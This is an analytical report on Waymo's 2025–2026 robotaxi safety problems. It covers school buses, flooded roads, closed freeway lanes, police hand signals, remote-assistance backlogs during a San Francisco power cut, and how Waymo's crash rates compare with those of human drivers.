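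The only public figure for encounters comes from Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, whom Blad quotes as saying that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. If that means 3,000, and Austin's one violation a week was the only one anywhere, the cars would have failed once in every 3,000 encounters. The rate would be higher if other cities had violations too. It also depends on what Waymo counts as an encounter, because passing a moving bus with its lights off doesn't test whether a car will stop.

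Waymo evidently has better information. Before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board considered the rates at which human drivers improperly pass school buses, but Waymo left them out of its report to NHTSA. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Together with a complete list of incidents for each software version, those counts would show whether each repair had worked and how Waymo's cars compared with human drivers.

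## Waymo on flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, 2026

Waymo refused to keep its cars off Austin's roads at school-bus times while it worked on a repair. In 2026, however, it responded to two other hazards, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, by restricting where and when its cars could drive while engineers improved the software. A developer can shrink the operational design domain (ODD) within hours, because doing so requires only a new map or a new instruction to the fleet. But Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after some of these restrictions, and in November California barred them from the state's freeways.

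### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

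The car had noticed the hazard but responded wrongly. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle but does not help in deep water. By a rough calculation, a 2.2-tonne car with an underside of eight square metres starts to float when the water rises about 28 centimetres above that underside. Moving water can push it sideways before then, as the tyres lose their grip. The software has to either infer the depth from clues such as a half-covered signpost or treat any large stretch of standing water as impassable.

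Waymo says the fault affects faster roads, where its cars may slow for a flooded lane but not stop. It does not explain why road speed matters. One possible reason is that stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous, so the software may require stronger evidence to stop there.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted its service with weather rules and map changes that excluded times and places where its cars were more likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. For the collisions with gates and chains, almost two and a half years had passed between the first collision and the decision to issue a recall.

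The restrictions were only an interim remedy, and they were too narrow. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The article does not give the speed limits on those streets. Restrictions designed for fast roads would not have covered slow streets, and if the streets were fast, the weather rules and maps had missed them.

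In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy. A June copy of the agency's listing, itsrecalled's *Waymo 5th Generation Ads recalled over injury risk* (2026), still describes the remedy as under development. Waymo does not appear to have filed the amended report since the letter.

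### Closure signs and cones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Five months later, its cars began entering sections of freeway that road crews had closed. The table combines dates from Waymo's June recall report to NHTSA with accounts of its November filing in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

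| Date in 2026 | Cars in closed areas | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One in Phoenix | None listed before 20 April |
| 19 April | Five in Phoenix | Begins a review on 20 April and restricts freeway driving until it has better information on closures |
| 18 May | Seven in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricts freeway driving again on 19 May, decides on a recall on 8 June and installs new software from 16 to 29 June |
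| 1 October to 6 November | Eight | Narrows the ODD on 6 November to reduce encounters with closures |
| 9 November | Three | Reports the events to NHTSA and later stops all driverless freeway service |

The Phoenix cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The Bay Area cars were already on the freeway and drove between the cones that separated their lane from a closed one. A list of planned closures could keep a car off a closed ramp, but it might not keep a car out of a closed lane on an open freeway. The April measures could therefore have worked as intended without preventing the events in May.

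Elliot Slade, a passenger on one ride in May, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police, and that the car sped up. Police chased it before it left the freeway and stopped in a residential area.

Waymo gave two causes for the fault. Its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A simple model of a planner shows how the two causes interact. The planner assigns a penalty to each possible path and chooses the path with the lowest. If C is the penalty for entering a construction zone, and p is the software's estimate of the chance that the cones mark one, the expected penalty is

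p × C

Suppose, for illustration, that braking hard behind a queue has a penalty of 10, entering a closed lane has a penalty of C, and p is the software's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed. If C is 8, the car will drive between the cones even when the software is certain that the lane is closed, because its priorities are wrong. Raising C to 15 corrects this, but only if the software recognises the closure. If p is 0.5, the expected penalty for entering is 7.5, so the car still goes in. Engineers could raise C to 100, but the car would then brake hard even if p were only 0.15, perhaps because of one stray cone.

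The school-bus fault that led to a recall was also an error of priority, because the software ranked clearing the way above staying stopped. Waymo did not report how many of the seven Bay Area cars had recognised the construction zone before they entered it. If most had, training on more images of cones would have helped little.

### What the June remedy changed

The software update that Waymo began installing on 16 June addressed both causes. It improved the recognition of freeway construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, a mild response that suits a detector that raises false alarms.

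Waymo also changed how its cars respond to emergency vehicles when the cars detect that they may be in a construction zone. Outside the software, it adopted new ways to identify planned closures and keep cars out of them, and expanded remote assistance's ability to help a car that had entered one. The reduced speed is important for remote assistance because a car at 70 mph travels more than 300 metres in ten seconds. Andrew Hawkins of the Verge points out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that communication delays become a big issue at that speed.

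Several of these measures take effect only once the car is inside the zone or detects that it might be, so Waymo evidently did not expect the other measures to keep every car out. Planning for that failure is good engineering practice, but the measures for a car already inside still work only if it detects that it might be there. If the car classifies a closed lane as open, it will neither slow down nor request help.

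Sources differ on when the cars returned to freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July. KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) described a two-month pause in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The pause had lasted 37 days by 25 June and 71 days by 29 July, so "two months" fits the later date.

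Both dates can be correct if Waymo restarted in stages, for example with a few cars or with employees as passengers, and opened freeways to the public about a month later. The wording "began to resume" supports this reading, as does the fact that some cars did not receive the new software until 29 June. Waymo has not published how far the cars drove in the first month or how many closures they encountered, so outsiders cannot tell how much testing the remedy had before the wider return to freeways.

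### The same mistake in the autumn

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers reports that the car briefly used the shoulder before police blocked it.

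The second incident also exposed a limit of the June remedy. Waymo said the improved response to emergency vehicles applied when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on any stretch of freeway, and news reports of this one do not mention construction.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways. The DMV called the vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported on 17 November in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that this affected five of the company's 13 operating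 areas. Waymo's cars continued to operate on ordinary streets.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One, 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns officers' hand signals. Hawkins told KJZZ that a software update for "these exact issues" had already reached the fleet, but only the update for hand signals had. Waymo said it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It had not announced a remedy by the end of the month.

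The June software did not solve the problem, and outsiders cannot tell whether it helped. Waymo listed 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn, since Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and opened freeways in Austin in September. If so, the rate per mile fell. To measure the effect, Waymo would have to count the closures its cars met in each period.

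It is also unclear why the autumn count starts in October. If no car entered a closed lane between late July and the end of September, a later software release could have brought the fault back in October, or crews could have started a type of roadworks that the cars had not encountered over the summer. If Waymo left out earlier events, the remedy failed before October.

Most of the listed events happened in groups: five cars on one day in April, seven on one day in May, and three on each of two days in November. Cars with the same software and similar routes tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Three cars entered the same closure at Burlingame. An automatic alert could have kept the second and third cars out if the system had recognised the first car's mistake and there had been enough time between the cars. The need for such an alert was already clear from Waymo's two pickup collisions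 in 2023.

### An officer out of sight

The hand-signal recall, 26E087, followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where officers were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled the car to stop and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the intersection looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

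A crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) probably describes the same event, though the public version omits the day. In the report, a Waymo car in Austin stopped at a police-controlled intersection one morning in May, moved off after cross traffic had cleared, and collided with a passenger car. The Waymo car was traveling at 8 mph, and nobody reported an injury.

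The software had recognised the signal at first. It then apparently dropped the instruction when the officer was no longer visible, although an order to stop remains in force until the officer changes it or leaves. Uber's software in Tempe had also discarded information it still needed. A detector that examines one image at a time would have found nothing wrong in Austin, because the intersection appeared clear in the image.

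Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. Public accounts of the recall do not mention any restriction on driving near police officers in the meantime. Such a rule would have been hard to write because officers can take over an intersection anywhere without notice.

Waymo has not published results from later encounters with officers. Useful tests of whether the update helps in similar situations would include a crossing guard who steps behind a van and a school bus whose stop arm is briefly hidden by a passing lorry. Engineers would also need to check for the opposite error, in which a car keeps waiting for an officer who has left. The Interstate 280 incident took place on the day the update was complete, and Hawkins says the car failed to detect some of an officer's hand movements. But the recall concerned intersections, so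 the incident does not show that the update failed to fix the problem it was meant to address.

### When a restriction works

Suppose that a fleet would meet a hazard E times, and that a restriction removes a share c of those encounters. The number left is

(1 − c) × E

For a ban on freeways, c is almost 1, because freeways are fixed and marked on the cars' maps. Waymo's June recall report lists no further events during the pause that began on 19 May. The same ban in November should be equally reliable for as long as it lasts.

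For a rule that keeps cars away from planned closures, c depends on the quality of the information. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95 per cent of closures appear in a schedule, 90 per cent of those start and end as scheduled in both place and time, and the details reach the cars in time in 98 per cent of cases. Then c is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.84, and the cars will still meet roughly one closure in six. If the software mishandles closures as often as before, those encounters will produce new incidents. A schedule of planned work also excludes emergency repairs and crash scenes.

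Floods are harder to locate than roadworks. A forecast covers a wide area, but the danger may be in one dip under a bridge, and water can collect there after the rain has stopped. Maps can mark places that have flooded before, but they can't mark every place that might flood for the first time. A car may already be driving in the area when conditions change, so the developer needs a way to get it out as well as a rule against entering.

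A car cannot follow a rule against entering closed lanes if its software does not recognise that a lane is closed. That information has to come from another source, such as a schedule, a road crew or another vehicle that has already entered the lane by mistake. The same applies to a flooded road if the software cannot judge the water's depth. A restriction based on a fixed map feature, such as road type, is therefore much more dependable than one based on a temporary hazard.

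Waymo started with narrower restrictions and then had to adopt broader ones. For floods, it relied on weather rules and map changes in April, then suspended service in two states in May. For freeways, it improved its information about closures in April, then introduced a new restriction on freeway driving in May. On 6 November it narrowed its operational design domain (ODD) to reduce encounters with closures. After three more cars had entered closed lanes and California had acted, it stopped all driverless freeway service.

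At the earlier rate of eight events in 37 days, the expected number for the three days after 6 November was less than one. The actual number was higher, but this does not prove that the narrower ODD made things worse, because three cars could have made the same mistake at a single closure. It also gives no evidence that the change helped.

Broad restrictions also have drawbacks. A car that cannot use the freeway makes the same trip on streets with more pedestrians and intersections, so part of the risk moves to those streets. The fleet also stops collecting examples of the situation engineers want to fix. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, which still provide some of that data. But as with Tesla's monitored robotaxis, these drives are weaker evidence of what the cars would do alone.

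### Koopman's third strike

Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall, counts three cases in which Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and then had further incidents: school buses, floods and construction zones. Koopman argues that a company that put safety first would have investigated urgently after the first Phoenix event on 11 April, without waiting for five more. He concludes that temporary operating restrictions are hard to carry out because no company can track every road hazard as it appears.

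Koopman also objects that the recalls came only after prominent news stories, although he accepts that this does not prove the stories caused them. His point is strongest for construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began its review nine days after the first event, and the company decided on a recall only after seven more cars had entered closed lanes. His point is weaker for the flood recall, because Waymo's recall report lists a single event and the company's Safety Board acted four days later. The flood recall also included the interim restriction, which partly answers Koopman's question of why Waymo did not treat its quick fixes as recalls from the start.

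Waymo presents the same sequence as evidence that its process works. In June it told Engadget that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily, notified regulators and then chosen to file a recall. In November it called the two new recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

Part of this defence is sound. The San Antonio restriction took effect on the day of the incident, and the May freeway restriction followed within a day. Waymo also appears to count its failures well. Most of the publicity in May was about one ride through a construction zone, but the recall report disclosed 13 events. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn events, so it recorded that fault before anyone had been hurt. It has not explained whether its own monitoring, passengers or the police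 alerted it to each event, and the first known warning of the hand-signal problem was a crash.

The decision to lift a restriction has been the weaker part of Waymo's process. The company returned to freeways after the April measures and again after the June software, and both times its cars entered closed lanes. Koopman asks what has changed to justify believing that the next quick fix will work, and whether a move to end-to-end machine learning has made such faults harder to repair. Waymo has not answered either question in its published statements.

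The California DMV says its restriction will remain until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, including evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News. The supervised freeway tests could supply some of that evidence if Waymo reported how many closures the cars encountered, how many they would have entered if the specialist had not intervened, and how many of those closures were missing from its maps.

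## The San Francisco power cut and the limits of remote help

Developers use restrictions to keep cars away from some situations the cars cannot handle, and rely on remote assistance for many of the rest. In Austin, a remote agent gave a Waymo car a wrong answer about a school bus. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many Waymo cars to request help at once. The surge delayed responses, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

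### What happens when a car asks

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers how their remote assistance works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied in writing, as did Waymo and the robotaxi company Zoox.

Waymo's driving software sends a request for help when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even if it could confidently carry on. Remote agents do not watch the cars continuously. Each request goes to an available agent trained for that kind of question, who then returns to the pool, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. Zoox says its helpers can see and hear what the car's software detects, and see what it is planning to do next.

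An agent's task may be as simple as checking whether a car is clean, or as complex as suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software can refuse a suggested path, for example because a cyclist is about to enter it, but it has no similar check on an agent's factual answers. Waymo says its agents never steer the cars. The company has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

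While a Waymo car waits for an agent to reply, it keeps control of its driving and usually resolves the question first. If it loses its connection, it can look for a place to pull over. Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe if nobody answers for any reason, for instance by pulling off the freeway. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that a car that requests help because it is unsure about a dark traffic signal waits until an agent has dealt with the request. A car with a working connection could therefore stay where it was if no agent answered.

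### Staffing, delay and the missing number

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the fleet at 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each agent, though not all the cars are on the road at once. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an agent in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad. The average time from request to answer, including the agent's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds".

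For a car stopped at a traffic light that has lost power, an extra tenth of a second of communication delay hardly matters compared with the number of remote agents available. Markey's office, however, regards the longer delay in communicating with agents in the Philippines as a safety risk.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request help. Waymo says that its requests per mile have fallen, and that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software drives because the software resolves most of them itself. That is a reasonable point about driving ability, but outsiders still need the number to judge whether 70 agents are enough. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 140 a minute. The fleet drives about 400 miles a minute, so the agents could handle any rate up to about one request every three miles, not counting those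 the software resolves.

### The power cut of 20 December

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco. The times below come from Waymo's filing with the commission and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
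|---|---|
| 12.00 | Some traffic signals are already dark. |
| 2.20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is in the way. |
| About 3.00 | Waymo begins bringing cars back because some of its own facilities have lost power. Emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline. |
| About 5.00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level. |
| 5.14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late. |
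| 5.43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car blocking a fire crew. Ten minutes later one is still on hold. |
| About 5.55 | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 6.00 to 8.00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about stalled cars. |

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

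Robotaxis made more than 1,500 long stops during the power cut, but only 829 cars were there. Several accounts, including one by the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), mistakenly give the number of stops as the number of stalled cars. Not every stop was at a dark signal. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if all the long stops had been at dark signals, there would have been about one long stop for every four crossings.

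The city identified 42 incidents involving automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked vehicles run by Muni, the city's public transport system, delaying one by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city believes its records omit many incidents because staff gave priority to the emergency, but it says it cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

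Detection worked well in the individual cars. They usually recognised a dark signal, treated it as a four-way stop, and asked for help when unsure. Stopping briefly to check was sensible, but stopping for minutes at a junction was not, especially when ambulances and fire engines were trying to get through.

### How a backlog forms

A fleet can come to a halt even when every car behaves as designed, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, about 17 requests arrive every minute and few cars wait long. If a power cut makes each car ask once every ten minutes, 100 requests arrive every minute and the backlog initially grows by 60 a minute.

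The growth slows because a waiting car does not ask anything new. If B cars are waiting, only the other 1,000 − B can send requests, so the backlog changes at the rate

dB/dt = (1000 − B)/10 − 40

Starting from zero, the number waiting after t minutes is

B = 600 × (1 − e^(−t/10))

About 380 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the number levels off at 600. Each car then waits 15 minutes for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give.

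Delays also continue after requests slow down. If, once 600 cars are waiting, the others each start asking for help only once every 30 minutes, the agents can keep up with new requests but still need about 42 minutes to clear the backlog. A similar backlog may help explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars returning to their depots would also have had to cross more dark signals.

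Companies that staff for an ordinary day assume that cars will need help at different times. When one event affects all the cars, many need help at once, and a larger fleet produces a larger surge. Zoox says it monitors how busy its helpers are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. In the example, doing this in the first few minutes would prevent most of the backlog. Waymo suspended rides about 55 minutes after its requests surged. In the example, the backlog would have reached its full size by then.

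Koopman told Fortune that the disruption was a failure of operational management, not of the software in the cars. The backlog is consistent with that, but the rule that made a car wait indefinitely for a response was also part of the system's design. With a time limit, the car could have treated a long wait like a lost connection and looked for somewhere to pull over, if traffic left it room.

Answering requests in order may not clear the road either. In an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents might need to free a particular car first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

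### Who noticed, and what Waymo changed

Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals during the first hours. The city says firefighters had already moved one Waymo car at 2.20 p.m., and dispatchers were calling about others from around 3 p.m. Those cars may have stopped for other reasons, but the calls were a warning that Waymo could have acted on before 5 p.m. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

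The hotline had also failed six months before the power cut. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response, and Waymo addressed the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

On 9 January Waymo refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo disclosed the number of stops three weeks later, but the city still lacks the location and duration of each stop.

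Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment. The requests had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo said it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet and giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out.

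By the end of January it had made two changes. One alerts staff when requests about failed signals suddenly increase. The other lets staff mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need to request help less often. The second addresses the backlog more directly, because an alert helps only if people act on it quickly. In the example, if marking the area reduced requests to one per car every 30 minutes from the start, about 33 would arrive each minute and the 20 agents could handle them.

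Fewer checks could also lead to more mistakes at junctions. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the power cut, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may ignore an officer's order. Waymo's later recall over hand signals shows that this weakness is real. To show that the repair works, Waymo would need to publish both waiting times and errors from another large power cut, which it does not appear to have done.

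At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives described other changes in less detail. They said they had improved staffing for major incidents, trained hotline staff and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first, but could not say how many staff they had added. City officials also wanted Waymo to connect its software to the city's "avoid the area" messages. During the power cut, the city had sent two of these messages about the fire on Grant Avenue, but a Waymo car still blocked a crew. Waymo's programme manager for incident response would not commit to this connection at the hearing.

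### Independence Day 2026

On 4 July, less than seven months after the power cut, Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco again. More than 100,000 people had gathered on the waterfront for fireworks, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, and that some ran out of power.

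As in December, many cars got stuck together, and some blocked travel lanes. In a letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the mayor said the cars had problems even before the fireworks and had trapped Muni shuttles by the end. More than 30 were stuck in the only parking area for the show. The head of the local firefighters' union said a line of the cars can stop because the first one cannot determine how to proceed.

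The cause was different, though. Heavy traffic filled the few roads in and out of the area, and nobody has shown that dark signals or a surge of requests for confirmation played a part. It is also unclear how well remote assistance worked that night. Even a prompt answer from remote staff could not have moved a car with a flat battery. Tow trucks were scarce and had trouble getting through the traffic, so some removals took three or four hours.

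Outsiders also disagree about how much of the congestion Waymo caused. SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026) reports that Uber blamed Waymo's cars for obstructing a few key roads. Uber competes with Waymo, but videos showed a long line of stalled Waymo cars on Edie Road, an important connecting street. Human drivers were struggling too. According to Uber's data, 66 per cent of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or slower by 9 p.m. The president of the city's Board of Supervisors called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things".

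No one could have expected the alert for failed signals or the blackout map to help on 4 July. The broader changes should have helped, because a better-staffed incident team can stop sending cars into a crowded area and bring others out early. Waymo also knew the date in advance this time. Cars still got stuck, despite advance planning and a geofence, a boundary on the cars' maps intended to manage traffic.

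The repair for the power cut therefore did not carry over to the July congestion, which also affected many cars at once, though this does not show that it would fail in a second power cut. Waymo said afterwards that it would apply what it learned to "major traffic disruptions", a wider category than the blackouts its January changes addressed. It has confirmed that some cars ran out of charge in the traffic, but not how many. Waymo can monitor battery charge throughout an evening and could have withdrawn cars before they ran low.

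## What crash records and mileage show about rare events

Waymo's cars have passed stopped school buses, driven into closed freeway lanes, and blocked streets, sometimes after the company had released a fix. They also crash much less often per mile than human drivers. Their low crash rate is the strongest evidence any developer has for its methods, and it's compatible with the repeated failures.

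### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers and updates it as its mileage grows. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with an injury, 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

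The table gives the main types of injury crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

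Crash counts vary by chance even when the underlying risk is constant. Waymo's rates imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. If the human rate is treated as exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 79 to 85 per cent. The interval for serious-injury crashes is wider, from about 85 to 99 per cent, because it is based on only three crashes, compared with an expected 58.

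The result also depends on the human crash rate chosen as the benchmark. Waymo uses police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 82 per cent below the corrected human rate and 74 per cent below the uncorrected one. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows a reduction of 82 per cent.

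Average human driving includes drunk and distracted driving. Waymo defends using it as the benchmark on the grounds that this is the driving its cars replace. An attentive, sober driver would be a stricter standard, and Waymo uses one in its collision avoidance tests. But nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover or how often they crash.

### Earlier studies and outside checks

Waymo employees published earlier versions of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises their findings at 7.1 million miles as 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. At 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. The estimates have changed little while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, so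 luck in the early miles is unlikely to explain them.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a comparison of liability claims by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so better equipment in the average car would not have closed much of the gap.

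The most independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It started with the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA, which at the time covered even trivial contact. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22 per cent met or possibly met that standard.

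Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower, with an interval from 60 to 75 per cent. The study is a preprint, and it still relies on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for the crash descriptions.

IIHS and Waymo disagree most about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes there only 35 per cent below the human rate, while Waymo claims 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two comparisons count different crashes, but their human benchmarks also differ greatly. IIHS uses a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for the whole urbanised area, while Waymo uses 6.71 for the parts where its cars drive. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.87. Most of the remaining difference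 probably comes from geography, since dense city streets have more crashes than suburbs. Even against 1.87, Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 64 per cent lower, so Waymo still does better than human drivers on a much less favourable benchmark, but by less than it claims.

Another difference is that a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, while about half of the Waymo cars in the crashes IIHS counted were empty. Jang compared crashes above a set level of severity and found an injury in 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars, against 66 per cent for human drivers. The share was 44 per cent for occupied driverless cars, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deploy show a similar reduction.

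Jang's main analysis compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it covers every company that files reports. Left turns across another vehicle's path accounted for less than half the share of driverless crashes that they did of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the automated car about eight times as often as it hit them. This comparison cannot show whether the cars crash less often, but it is consistent with Waymo's finding that they do best at intersections.

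Jang also found a weakness in relying on companies' own accounts of crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. A language model classified only seven of these the same way from the written descriptions. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result, but researchers who judge responsibility from the descriptions may adopt the company's view without noticing.

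Crash rates have differed between companies, so Waymo's record cannot be used to judge the others. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless service in San Francisco with human ride-hail driving. Waymo's crash rate was below the human benchmark, and Cruise's was well above it. Most other companies still publish too little mileage data for anyone to repeat the comparison. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS says it wants regulators to close this gap.

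### Has the crash rate fallen?

Waymo crashes have increased as the fleet has grown. In Los Angeles County the company reported 69 in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). More than 80 per cent of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, and in 82 of them the Waymo was stopped.

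The crash rate per mile, by contrast, has fallen, according to the newspaper's own analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026), which relays the newspaper's figures, reports a drop from 57 crashes per million miles to fewer than six. The starting figure probably means little, because Waymo drove only about 140,000 driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2023, and eight crashes would have been enough to produce that rate.

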